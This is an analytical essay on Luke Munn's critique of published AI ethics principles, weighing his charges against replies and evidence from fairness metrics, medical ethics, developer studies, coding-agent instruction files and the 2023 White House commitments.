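# Luke Munn's "The uselessness of AI ethics" and the dispute over AI ethics principles

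## What Munn argued and the criticism he built on

Luke Munn, a media scholar then at Western Sydney University, argued in *The uselessness of AI ethics* that the ethical principles governments, companies and professional bodies publish for artificial intelligence do very little to prevent harm. The journal *AI and Ethics* put the article online on 23 August 2022. Munn thought the principles were too vague to apply and too remote from the industry's daily work, and he pointed out that nobody is penalized for ignoring them. He also called the work on them dangerous because, in his view, it diverts money and skilled people from efforts that would help more.

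AI ethics principles are short published lists of values, such as fairness and transparency, meant to guide how people build and use AI. Their publishers also call them guidelines or codes. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) quotes two typical entries from large technology companies' lists: "AI systems should treat all people fairly" and "AI should be socially beneficial".

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 of these lists, 88 per cent of which had come out after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for more than a third, and no African or South American country had one of its own. Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (doing no harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle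 appeared in all of them. The documents also disagreed considerably about what each principle means, why it matters, whom it concerns and how to carry it out. On transparency, for instance, some called for developers to disclose source code, and others called for disclosure of a system's limitations or of investments in AI. A later review, *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022), covered 200 documents.

Munn takes his list of common principles from Floridi and Cowls (2019). Their paper, *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, condenses 47 principles from six prominent documents into five. Beneficence means that AI should do good, and non-maleficence that it should do no harm. Autonomy means that people keep the power to decide, including what to hand over to a machine. Justice covers fair treatment and a fair share of the benefits. These four come from medical ethics, the best-known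 example of principlism, the approach that governs a field through a few general moral principles. Floridi and Cowls added explicability, which covers both how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works.

The five principles do not fully match those in the larger survey. Beneficence appears in only 41 of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues read, and autonomy in only 34. Privacy is a separate principle in their survey but falls under non-maleficence in the shorter scheme. Some of these differences come only from how the principles are grouped. But Floridi and Cowls concede that the documents often use similar terms for different things, and Munn's argument starts from that point.

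### The argument step by step

Munn gives three causes for the failure of principles and then draws consequences from them:

1. **The principles are meaningless.** People disagree deeply about what fairness, privacy or well-being is. A company can therefore define the word to suit a product it has already planned, and tick the box.
2. **They are isolated.** Engineers work in an industry, and come out of degree courses, that largely ignore ethics. A code that deals with a single product arrives too late to touch the culture behind it.
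3. **They are toothless.** No one enforces them. They also fit comfortably with existing business aims, so companies can adopt them without changing much.
4. **The result is a principles-to-practice gap**, a distance between what the published principles say and what developers and companies do.
5. **Operationalisation will not easily close the gap.** Operationalisation means turning a general principle into requirements whose fulfilment someone can check. Munn expects it to be "difficult or even impossible", since designers must first settle conflicts between principles and then build the outcome into actual features.
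6. **Resources are limited.** In what Munn calls a "zero-sum world", money and expertise spent on principles are lost to better work, so the turn to principles is dangerous as well as useless.
7. **Other approaches deserve the effort.** Munn recommends thinking more broadly, about AI justice, which looks past the single system to the social inequalities around it, and more narrowly, about accuracy, auditing and enforceable accountability.

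The first three steps are separate charges, and answering one does not answer the others. If a legislature attached fines to a list of principles, that would address the third charge, but a court would still have to work out what "fair" meant.

The second step has the weakest support. Munn's evidence is largely about how technology companies treat their own staff. He cites a survey of more than 200 women with long careers in Silicon Valley, 60 per cent of whom reported unwanted sexual advances, and a lawsuit over racist conditions at a factory. He concludes that unethical AI is the "logical byproduct of an unethical industry". That may well be true, but he infers the link from workplaces to products. On education, he cites a study of 12 Australian university curricula, which focused on professionalism and included little about the good of society or the planet. Green had pointed to a crowdsourced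 list of more than 300 courses on technology ethics. The list does not show how many future engineers take these courses, but it is some evidence against Munn's description of AI development as an "ethically empty milieu".

Munn's charge that principles are "dangerous" depends on the sixth step, for which he gives no figures. He would need to show that the people and money now going into principles would otherwise go into something like auditing, and that auditing would work better. The first is far from obvious when the money is a philosopher's university salary or a company's public relations budget. The sixth step is also in some tension with the third, because if principles cost companies as little as Munn suggests there, companies have not diverted much by writing them.

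The philosopher Björn Lundgren, who wrote a reply in defence of ethical guidelines, points out that the "AI ethics" of Munn's title is also the name of a field of study, while Munn's examples nearly all concern guidelines. Lundgren argues that the criticism would not apply to the field, because most of Munn's points are about putting policy into practice and a theoretical inquiry does not fail on those grounds. Munn partly guards against this objection in his introduction, where he adopts a narrow dictionary sense of ethics, "a set of moral principles", and says that the flood of principles is "largely useless", which is milder than the title.

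But he does not keep to the narrow sense throughout. In the passage on limited resources, he judges "ethics work to-date", which would include a lot of research as well as the lists. The AI justice he recommends is also ethical inquiry by any ordinary standard. So Lundgren is right about the title, and the thesis worth testing is the narrower claim that published lists of principles achieve little. Munn seems to have been willing to discuss it in that form. The abstract for his debate with the researcher Erich Prem that December, TU Wien's *The Uselessness of AI Ethics* (2022), includes the phrase "apparent uselessness" and the question of how to make use of ethical principles.

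### Ethics washing and the earlier critics

Much of the third step rests on the idea of ethics washing, a term modelled on "greenwashing". Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, reviewed the definitions in the scholarly literature and found that they all fit one scheme, in which an organisation signals a commitment to ethics but its behaviour or intentions do not sufficiently match the signal. A company that behaves badly without signalling such a commitment is therefore not ethics washing.

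Their main example is an advisory council that Google announced in March 2019 to help it apply its AI principles. The members were unpaid outsiders who would meet four times a year, and Google's research teams were free to ignore their advice. Google dissolved the council after nine days, amid criticism of its membership.

Biddle and colleagues base their account of ethics washing on behaviour alone, because outsiders can observe it. Munn describes ethics washing as a means of dodging regulation, which is a claim about motive, and motives are harder to establish than a mismatch between words and deeds. His claim also seems to conflict with his second step, where ethical questions never occur to the people who make the technology. Both can be true if the people who overlook ethics are, say, engineers and the people dodging regulation are executives or lobbyists, but he does not say so.

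Biddle and colleagues cite Munn as an example of the view that AI ethics discourse as a whole is little more than ethics washing. This is not quite fair to him, because two of his three charges involve no bad faith. A vague principle in an industry with no interest in ethics would fail even if everyone who signed it were sincere.

The suspicion about corporate motives was several years old when Munn took it up. Paul Nemitz, an adviser at the European Commission, gave an early and influential version of it in *Constitutional Democracy & Technology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He argued that corporations were delaying the debate on law by financing work on AI ethics "in a move of genius". Nemitz called ethics a good thing, particularly inside companies where it goes beyond legal duties, but he objected to it as a replacement for legislation because that cuts out the democratic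 process.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made the charge as a member of the 52-person expert group that wrote the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI. He attacked the guidelines in a newspaper article as soon as they appeared in April 2019. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* explains that by ethics washing he means companies taking part in ethical debate to postpone or prevent regulation. It also describes how a warning about long-term risks was reduced to a footnote after members of the group threatened to withdraw. Munn quotes Metzinger's description of the guidelines as "lukewarm" and "deliberately vague", but leaves out that Metzinger also thought they were the best in the world on the subject, a remark that appears in the excerpts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*.

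Later in 2019, Rodrigo Ochigame, writing in The Intercept, extended the accusation to universities. He argued that Silicon Valley's promotion of "ethical AI" was a lobbying strategy that had "enrolled academia to legitimize itself".

Other critics focused more on what the documents lacked than on motive. Munn reports that Thilo Hagendorff examined 22 sets of guidelines and found that they had no means of enforcement and that economic incentives easily overrode their values. Anaïs Rességuier and Rowena Rodrigues argued that AI ethics has no force because people use it as a substitute for regulation, which it was never designed to be.

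Munn's closest forerunner is Green, who a year earlier had called technology ethics "vague and toothless" and described how companies absorb it into their own "logics and incentives". Munn quotes both phrases. Green also complained that technology ethics focuses on individual engineers' choices and overlooks business models and corporate power. Munn's second step is similar but puts more weight on culture and schooling. Little in the first three steps was therefore new in 2022, and Munn acknowledges that he is joining "a growing sea of voices".

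Munn adds the claim about wasted resources and reaches a harsher verdict than the critics he draws on. Nemitz wanted law alongside ethics. Green took the desirability of ethics for granted and held that the real dispute was over what counts as ethics and who gets to define it. Munn draws on both and concludes that the effort spent on principles should go elsewhere. That conclusion depends on whether principles change what developers and companies do, and on whether justice, audits and law would do better.

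### "Ethics bashing" and the case against principles

Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar, had warned against this sort of escalation before Munn wrote, in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020). She agreed that technology companies use ethics as a façade, but she worried that critics would come to accept the companies' idea of what ethics is. Once "ethics" means an advisory board or a self-regulation scheme, people dismiss moral philosophy along with the board. They treat it as a communications strategy, a rival to political organising, or academic talk about problems that need practical answers. Bietti defends ethics as a mode of inquiry, a way of judging between competing policies, including self-regulation and law.

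Munn's definition avoids most of this problem. He makes moral judgements throughout the article, and his recommendations rest on a view about what societies owe to the people most harmed by AI. But when he calls "ethics work" in general dangerous, the warning applies to his own work too. A reader who knew only the title would also be confused in the way Bietti describes.

Edward Harcourt, a philosopher and interim director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, raises a different concern in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (2026). He notes that most people now know the term "ethics-washing". He worries that criticism of AI can become a way for people to hide their own responsibility for the values these systems embody.

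Gijs van Maanen, who works on the ethics and politics of data, accepts Bietti's distinction between ethics and its corporate uses but is less willing to clear ethics of blame. He suggests that ethicists' preoccupation with principles and theory may help companies take ethics over so easily. Floridi and Cowls are his main example. A company can publish a framework of general values without anyone having to study what the company is doing.

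As an alternative, Van Maanen draws on Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin, who served in the 1970s on an American commission on research with human subjects. Its members came from very different backgrounds, yet they could usually agree about what to do in a particular case, even when they disagreed about the principles behind their answers. Van Maanen wants data ethics to start the same way, with close knowledge of a concrete situation and comparison with similar ones.

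He offers this as one of several possible factors, including academic funding and lobbying, which he mentions but does not examine. A commission of about a dozen people discussing medical research is also very different from an industry with products in every country, where someone has to write rules for strangers to follow. Still, his account is a more precise version of Munn's first charge than Munn's own. On this view, starting from general principles makes vagueness unavoidable, even with better drafting.

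## Are the principles too vague to guide anyone?

Munn uses examples from published lists to support the charge that principles are meaningless. One, from the Montreal declaration on responsible AI, is that AI should promote the "well-being of all sentient creatures". Munn objects that information technology helps people communicate and do business but also adds to carbon emissions, so AI may improve life for humans while making it worse for other creatures.

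A European advisory group on ethics has called for AI to protect the basic preconditions for life on the planet. Supporters of free trade and deregulation could say that their policies do this by making people more prosperous, and Munn notes that even the oil and gas industry promotes AI in the name of sustainability. He also points out that scholars have never agreed on a definition of privacy, and that the most influential accounts treat it as a collection of quite different interests.

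Munn draws one conclusion from examples that involve three separate problems. A term can be vague, so that nobody can say what it requires in a particular case. People can disagree about a term even when each uses it precisely. Principles can conflict even when everyone agrees on what they mean. More detailed drafting helps with vagueness, but it does not determine which of two conflicting principles should give way. Nor does it settle a disagreement, which requires common ground or someone with the authority to choose.

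The well-being example is mainly about conflict, and it works only because "well-being" has enough meaning for readers to see that a ruined habitat is bad for the animals in it. The oil and gas example is weaker. Munn cites a review article on big data with "sustainable exploration" in its title, which shows that people in the industry use the word "sustainable", perhaps wrongly. If the word had no meaning, critics could not accuse them of misusing it. Privacy is a better example of real disagreement, although people who define it differently may still agree that publishing a patient's medical records violates it.

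Munn separates some of these problems when he discusses operationalisation, using two tensions borrowed from J. Krijger. Inter-principle tension arises when principles conflict in one design. A lender, for example, may need to collect little data to respect its customers' privacy, but a lot of data to judge whether they can afford a loan. Intra-principle tension arises when designers try to give a single principle a technical form. Munn presents this as the difficulty of building features and interfaces. Krijger also had a harder problem in mind. One principle can have several technical definitions that exclude each other, and fairness is the standard example.

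### Two ways for a test to be fair

Suppose a test predicts which people will commit another crime. It flags 80 per cent of those who will (the "true cases") and 20 per cent of those who will not. These rates are the same in two groups of 100 people, but the share of true cases (the "base rate") differs between the groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 50 | 20 |
| True cases flagged | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
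| Others wrongly flagged | 10 of 50 | 16 of 80 |
| Flags that are right | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |

The test makes errors at the same rate in both groups, so it is fair in one sensible meaning of the word. It is unfair in another, because a flag is much less reliable in group B, and a judge who treated all flags alike would be wrong about half of the flagged people there.

Before the test, the odds that someone is a true case are 1 to 1 in group A and 1 to 4 in group B. The test flags true cases at four times the rate of other people, so a flag multiplies the odds by four in either group. The odds become 4 to 1 in group A, a probability of 80 per cent, and 1 to 1 in group B, a probability of 50 per cent. When the error rates are equal, groups with different odds before the test will also have different odds after a flag, unless the test never flags anyone wrongly. In that case every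 flag is right, whatever the base rate.

Someone could improve the test for group B until its flags were also right 80 per cent of the time. If it still caught 16 true cases, it could wrongly flag only 4 of the other 80 people, or 5 per cent. People in group A who were not going to reoffend would then be four times as likely to be flagged as their counterparts in group B.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) gives the general relation:

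false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

Here p is the base rate and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flags that are right. The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that the test flags, and the false negative rate is the share of true cases that it misses. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate.

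This happened with COMPAS, a risk tool that American courts use. Journalists argued that it was biased because it wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Others answered that its estimates were equally reliable for both groups. Both sides could be right because the tool was imperfect and the two groups reoffended at different rates, 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants in the data.

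Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores, which give each person a probability instead of a flag. Their first condition is that scores should be calibrated, so that among people in either group with a score of 70 per cent, about 70 per cent are true cases. The second is that true cases should have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who are not true cases should also have the same average score in both groups. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem applies to human judges as well as software, and Kleinberg and colleagues decline to say which condition to give up.

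The conflict is a little narrower than people sometimes suggest. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) proves that calibrated scores can sometimes produce equal error rates at a single cutoff for both groups. In the example above, flagged people could get a score of 80 per cent in group A and 50 per cent in group B, while everyone else gets 20 per cent in group A and about 6 per cent in group B. Every score is then accurate, and a cutoff of 40 per cent produces the same flags and error rates as before. But anyone who sees only the flag still has the original problem.

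Some of the competing measures may also be worse than others. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) criticises the false positive rate because it depends heavily on who else is in the group. If 50 low-risk people joined group A and the test flagged none of them, the group's false positive rate would fall from 20 to 10 per cent, even though the same ten people would still be wrongly flagged. Making predictions worse can also lower the rate. So argument might resolve some of the disagreement about fairness, and a company can pick a bad measure.

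Munn can take all this as proof that the word "fairness" settles nothing. Lundgren, who cites Kleinberg and colleagues in his reply, takes it as a reason to keep the principle general. If no system can satisfy every reasonable measure of fairness, and the best choice varies with the context, a principle that fixed one measure for all cases would often be wrong. He thinks the principle should name the value in general terms, and the guideline should require developers to choose a measure and publish their choice.

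I think Lundgren is right only up to a point. The word "fairness" does rule some things out, such as a test that wrongly flagged 60 per cent of the other people in group B. Only 16 of its 64 flags there would be right, and group B would be worse off by both measures. But a developer has to build one of the two versions of the test described above, and the word doesn't determine which.

### The comparison with medicine

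Medicine also relies on general principles, and its list is similar to those written for AI. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, asked why an approach that took hold in medicine might still fail in AI. He calls terms like fairness and dignity "essentially contested concepts", meaning that people can reasonably hold conflicting views of them, which lead to different requirements in practice. Medicine has ways of dealing with these conflicts, and he identifies four things it has that AI development lacks.

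Medicine has a common aim, backed by fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to put someone else's interests first. Doctors disagree about what health is, but they are all supposed to serve the patient. A company's AI developers have no equivalent of the patient, and their main duty is to shareholders. AI also lacks medicine's long professional history and settled norms. The American Medical Association published its first code of ethics in 1847, and later standards responded to particular abuses, including Nazi experiments and the Tuskegee syphilis study in the United States. AI developers come from many disciplines and build systems for almost any purpose, so they have no comparable account of what a good developer does.

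Medicine has also tested its methods for turning principles into practice. Ethics committees and professional boards assess difficult cases, and clinicians rely more on precedents and local policies than on the principles themselves. This resembles the case-based approach that van Maanen recommends. Finally, doctors are legally and professionally accountable. A negligent doctor can face a malpractice claim or lose their licence, whereas a software engineer usually needs no licence.

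The comparison with medicine partly counts against Munn, who quotes Mittelstadt's complaint about "vague, high-level principles" but does not discuss the comparison. If equally general words can guide doctors, generality alone does not make a principle meaningless. The two fields differ in the institutions that work out what the principles require.

The comparison with medicine only partly supports Lundgren, though. He says AI guidelines are in their "methodological adolescence", and medicine's history suggests that good standards do take a long time to develop. But time alone will not give developers a duty to the people their systems affect. Mittelstadt also points out that people who agree on a principle may still disagree on the requirements derived from it, because each step involves a new moral choice that needs its own justification. The wide overlap between published lists of principles,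 which Lundgren cites as a sign of emerging consensus, is therefore weak evidence that their authors would agree on a single design.

### Lundgren's reply and Requirement 41

Lundgren grants that general principles are not enough, but denies that disagreement over definitions makes guidelines useless. People who define privacy differently still agree about much of what it covers. A guideline can build on an existing law such as the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, or apply the strictest view of privacy that fits the situation. It can also require a company to write a data protection policy, set up safeguards to support it and show it to outsiders. Where principles conflict, a guideline can require developers to decide between them and explain the decision.

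Lundgren also thinks Munn expects too much of operationalisation. Munn writes as if a principle must end up as a finished technical feature. Lundgren thinks it is enough if a non-ethicist can tell whether the developer has met the requirement. Developers can decide how to meet it, which also keeps the guideline from going out of date when the technology changes.

His main example is *D3.2 Guidelines for the development and use of SIS* (Brey, Lundgren and colleagues, 2019), which he helped to write for SHERPA, a European research project. It sets out rules for "smart information systems", its term for AI and big data systems. The team started from more than 70 existing guidelines, selected 25 for closer study and settled on seven general principles, close to those of the European Commission's expert group. They then broke the principles down into over 70 requirements and assigned the requirements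 to project phases, from planning to deployment.

Some of these requirements pass Lundgren's test easily. One is to keep a log of who has access to information that could affect security or privacy. An auditor can ask to see the log. By contrast, Requirement 41, which Lundgren presents as an example of how to handle conflict, requires developers to ensure that trade-offs between explainability and performance are "appropriately balanced" for the context. Its examples are healthcare, where accuracy may matter more than explainability; policing, where explainability is much more important; and recruitment, where both are "similarly valued".

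This gives more guidance than the word "transparency" does, and a police force would have trouble defending the purchase of an unexplainable system for a small gain in accuracy. But "appropriately balanced" fails the test, because two competent reviewers could disagree about the same system and nothing in the wording would settle the matter. For recruitment, the requirement establishes that both values count but gives no help with the hard part, which is weighing them. It also doesn't require developers to record or publish the balance they chose, although Lundgren's argument depends on their doing so.

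SHERPA's own researchers heard a similar objection. *Report of Interview Analysis* (Iordanou, Christodoulou and Antoniou, 2020) describes eight interviews about a short version of the guideline. One interviewee objected to an item on trade-offs, numbered 43 there and probably the counterpart of Requirement 41, because development teams are always making trade-offs and "can therefore always claim to meet this proposal". Another found the guideline more concrete than most, and the overall response was favourable. Eight interviews, some with people recruited through the project's own contacts, are weak evidence either way, but the objection about trade-offs is sound whoever makes it. Brey and colleagues themselves say that the guideline is ready for managers and ethics officers but "not, perhaps, directly usable by system developers", who would need training first.

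Requirement 41 could easily be rewritten to make the developer state which value took priority, give the reasons, name the person who approved the decision and publish all of this before release. Anyone could check whether the developer had done so, but that would show only that someone had made a choice, not that it was a good one. A company could still pick the measure of fairness that makes its product look best, much as Munn fears, but it would have to do so in public, where critics could show what the measure leaves out.

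Lundgren adds that users could then decide whether to accept a product built on that choice, though he admits this is an imperfect solution when the available products are much alike. It doesn't help a defendant whom a court assesses with a risk tool, because the court chooses the tool.

### Tools and trust marks

A 2026 study gives some idea of how far efforts to put AI principles into practice have come since Munn wrote. In *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools*, Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues examined a catalogue of tools for this purpose kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In July 2025 the catalogue listed 938 tools, including software, checklists and training courses. Of these, 24 were trust marks, which certify that a system or organisation meets certain criteria.

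Transparency had the most tools, followed by fairness and robustness. Explainability and digital security had far fewer, and environmental sustainability had very few. Papademas and colleagues suggest that tools appear where the work is easiest or the demand greatest, which explains the pattern better than vagueness does. Munn considers sustainability close to an empty term and might expect it to have few tools, but fairness is at least as contested, and developers have built a great many tools for it. A tool for detecting bias still has to use some measure of fairness, and its existence does not show that its users thought about which one.

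The researchers cite Munn several times and take the shortage of educational tools as support for his picture of an "ethically empty milieu". That support is modest, since one wouldn't expect a catalogue of tools to include most university courses. They also relied on the OECD's own labels and counted the tools available. Their figures show that "difficult or even impossible" was too pessimistic about producing tools, but they don't measure how many developers use the tools or whether they work.

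The trust marks concentrate on testing finished systems and monitoring them in use, and they cover planning and data collection much less. By the time a system is finished, its developer has already decided what it should predict and which data to train it on. Papademas and colleagues warn that flaws discovered at that stage may be too costly to fix. SHERPA's guideline tries to avoid this problem by setting requirements for the earliest phases of a project.

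## Do principles change what developers and companies do?

Munn expects that developers and companies will usually fail to act on even a well-drafted requirement, because developers work in an industry that ignores ethics and companies face no penalty for breaking their promises. He bases the claim about developers on an experiment and some interviews.

### Developers

The experiment concerned the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body for computing. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Each participant imagined starting as lead developer at a fictional company and then read 11 short cases, most of them based on questions that programmers had posted online. In one case, the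 developer could download data to a personal hard drive to keep working at home, or stay late at the office. Participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

The researchers randomly chose about half the participants, told them that the company's culture rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version of it. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly in any of the 11 cases, among either the students or the professionals.

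Munn concludes that "Developers did not alter their established ways of working." But the researchers acknowledge that they measured what people said they would do, not what they did at work. Munn also omits that the researchers told the control group the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The experiment therefore compared a written code with a general appeal to ethics. Nobody answered the questions without such an appeal, so if it makes people more careful, it could have done so in both groups.

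The experiment could also have missed a modest effect. With roughly 50 professionals in each group, it would usually have failed to detect a code that changed one in ten people's answers. In the hard-drive case, 59 of the 63 students chose to stay late, so the code could have improved very few answers. The ACM code covers computing in general, so the result applies only indirectly to principles written for AI.

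McNamara and colleagues also list eight earlier studies of codes of ethics in other fields, which Munn doesn't mention. Six found fewer unethical decisions where there was a code, and two found no significant effect. These studies make "useless" a risky conclusion from one null result, though they don't prove that codes improve conduct, because they too looked at simulated decisions.

The experiment also suggests that knowing about a real scandal might work better than principles. One case resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's cars ran software that cut emissions only during official tests. None of the 19 students who recognised the story said they would write such software, while the other students were significantly more willing. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, so knowing the story may not explain the result. Still, the result fits van Maanen's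 view that people reason better from cases than from principles.

Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019) interviewed six people at five companies for *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*. The companies ranged from firms with fewer than 25 employees to a consultancy with more than 100,000. All six people said that taking ethics into account was useful to their organisation, but that their AI development practices did not do so. Munn reports both answers without discussing them further.

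The rest of the interviews went differently, because the researchers mostly avoided the word "ethics" and asked about practical matters such as documentation, errors and harm. Every company had concerns about these matters, and most had acted on some of them. Developers recorded who had made which decision, ran audits and studied their training data. One company had removed functions from a medical system to make it more predictable. Munn's claim that ethical dilemmas "never even enter the frame" is therefore too strong, even on the evidence he cites.

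The developers' concern had limits, though. They thought of harm mainly as physical injury and often ignored wider effects on society. They expected users to judge a system's suggestions critically, yet thought users would gain little from learning how the system worked. They usually explained their sense of responsibility in terms of money, customers or the law.

The medical developer said that strict regulation had already settled many of these questions, so the team thought about ethics "even less". Vakkuri and colleagues conclude that regulation forces developers to deal with ethical issues and makes them more aware of those issues, but the developer's remark supports only the first claim.

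Munn also quotes a later study by the same group, which describes "complete ignorance of ethical consideration" in start-ups. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) summarises what seems to be the same research, a set of interviews at three Finnish healthcare start-ups. It quotes a milder finding, that developers recognised transparency as an objective but did not formally pursue it.

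### Instructions for coding agents

Those interviews took place before developers began handing much of their work to coding agents, AI systems that write and change software with some independence. Developers give these agents standing instructions in configuration files, which show what developers ask for more directly than an interview can. For *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) collected 40,079 of these files from 8,893 public software projects. They used two language models to look for statements matching any of the Australian government's eight AI ethics principles, and compared samples of the results with human judgements.

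They found such statements in 39.4 per cent of the files and 61.5 per cent of the projects. Typical instructions tell the agent to get a person's approval before deleting anything, to keep passwords out of published code, or to admit that it has not tested its work. Accountability was the most common theme, appearing in 20.6 per cent of files. Fairness appeared in 5.6 per cent, and the well-being of people, society and the environment in 0.6 per cent.

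In a sample the researchers read closely, 57 per cent of the passages mentioned developers, maintainers or other members of the project's community, and only 20 per cent mentioned end users or society. The 93 fairness files in the sample dealt with matters such as translation and access for disabled people, and none dealt with discrimination or bias.

Gao and colleagues matched the content of the instructions to the principles but did not ask why developers had written them, so the 39.4 per cent cannot be attributed to published principles. Programmers had good reasons to keep passwords secret long before anyone drew up principles for AI. The researchers also did not test whether the agents obey the instructions, nearly all of which are requests in ordinary language. Settings, scripts and similar files, some of which can block an action, made up only 1.4 per cent of the files with ethics-related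 content.

In both the files and the 2019 interviews, developers attend to the parts of ethics that overlap with good engineering, such as keeping records and avoiding damage, and pay much less attention to people outside the project. So Munn is wrong to call AI development "ethically empty", but this evidence gives some support to his underlying worry that AI's makers don't see the people it harms. However, the files come from public projects of every kind, and a project that builds a text editor, for example, may have little occasion to discriminate against anyone.

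### Google's council and the test of power

A company can assign someone to think about outsiders even if its developers don't. Google's external council of 2019 was supposed to do something like this by advising on matters such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Munn uses it as an example of oversight without power because it could not veto a project. He doesn't mention that Google dissolved it after nine days, which would have strengthened his case.

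Biddle and colleagues propose a test for whether an ethics office has any power, based on a 1971 theory of how departments gain influence over one another. The office must help the organisation cope with uncertainty, such as how a product will affect people or how regulators will react to it. It must also be hard to replace. And it must be central, meaning that its work connects with other departments' work and that the organisation's main work would soon suffer if the office closed. Biddle and colleagues call an office merely symbolic if it entirely lacks any of the three.

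The council would have failed on centrality, since product teams could have carried on the same way without it. Biddle and colleagues also see no sign that it helped Google cope with uncertainty. Its members may have known things that Google's staff did not, but that would not have been enough. Because the council closed almost at once, this assessment covers only its design, and nobody can say what its advice would have achieved.

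Google gave way to critics inside and outside the company, which counts against the idea that nothing changes what these companies do. Biddle and colleagues name three sources of pressure that could make a company need a real ethics office: customers and the public, governments, and people it cannot easily do without, such as major investors or scarce staff. The pressure on Google closed an ethics body instead of strengthening one, but it worked within days and without any legal penalty. Biddle and colleagues doubt that outsiders can often sustain such pressure, since campaigners have limited money and the public rarely knows what a company is doing.

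Power doesn't guarantee good conduct either. An ethics office may have authority but too few staff, or it may waive its own rules when a deadline is close. It may even help hide misconduct. Biddle and colleagues therefore list questions for investigators to ask. Two of the most useful are whether the office can refuse to approve a project and whether it has ever done so.

An ethics office can also lose influence over time. Frimpong (2026) argues in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* that this has happened under competitive pressure at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, while the formal structures stayed in place. The argument is plausible, but it relies on public documents and reports, which are weak evidence of who won a dispute inside a company.

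### Promises to the White House

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments were public promises with no legal penalty for breaking them. They were more specific than most lists of principles, so they give some idea of what companies do when promises are clearer but still not enforced.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that each company had met them. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

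The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy of it. Wang and colleagues report a poor average score in both their summary (17 per cent) and their detailed results (23 per cent). The two figures differ because one company, Palantir, has a score of zero in one place and 100 per cent in another.

A low score does not show that a company broke its promise, because only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything about what they had done. A company that guards its model weights well but says nothing about it scores zero, even though it may have good security reasons for not disclosing this.

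A high score can mislead too. The best average, 92 per cent, was for marking audio and images as AI-generated, but half the companies had no models that produce audio or images and so met most or all of those indicators automatically. The researchers also gave credit for any reasonable step towards a vague goal. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents child abuse from being detected.

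It is even harder to tell whether the promises caused any of this conduct. Wang and colleagues did not score the companies before they signed or compare them with companies that never signed. One of their search tools covered company actions from the beginning of 2023, about six months before the first promises. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but doing so also advertises the models. The companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, and those that signed two months later averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' practices were already closer to the commitments.

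The study still gives some support to Munn. Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, the people who deal with misuse and harm. This indicator is the closest to Biddle and colleagues' test, and most companies published nothing that would satisfy it. Wang and colleagues partly blame the design of the commitments, which didn't require anyone to monitor them or report on progress. They recommend that future commitments be precise, suited to each company's business and open to public checking.

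### Can principles change a culture?

Elizabeth Seger, a researcher on AI governance, thinks critics overlook one of the main effects of principles, their "cultural influence". She was answering Mittelstadt and others rather than Munn, and she agrees with them that it is hard to turn general principles into rules. But she argues that principles also give developers a shared vocabulary, which affects the problems they notice and the solutions they consider. Over time, in her view, a principle can become a norm, so that people who ignore it lose the respect of their colleagues.

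Seger thinks this matters because no set of rules covers every decision, and people follow rules better when they believe in them. A doctor who respects patients' autonomy will make sure they understand a treatment before they consent to it, whereas one who thinks that "doctor knows best" will just get the signature. The medical developer in the interviews, who thought less about ethics because regulation had dealt with it, is a mild example of what she fears will happen with rules alone. She recommends regulation to set a minimum and principles to build support for it.

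Seger's evidence is mostly the history of medicine, where respect for autonomy replaced the older attitude. But courts and legislators were also changing the rules on consent and research in those years, so we can't tell from this history how much the principle contributed. She has no measurements of AI developers' attitudes. The experiment with the ACM code doesn't refute her, since a few minutes' reading is unlikely to change a profession's culture. The configuration files are a little more of a problem for her, because fairness is among the most common principles in published lists, yet no file in the fairness sample dealt with discrimination.

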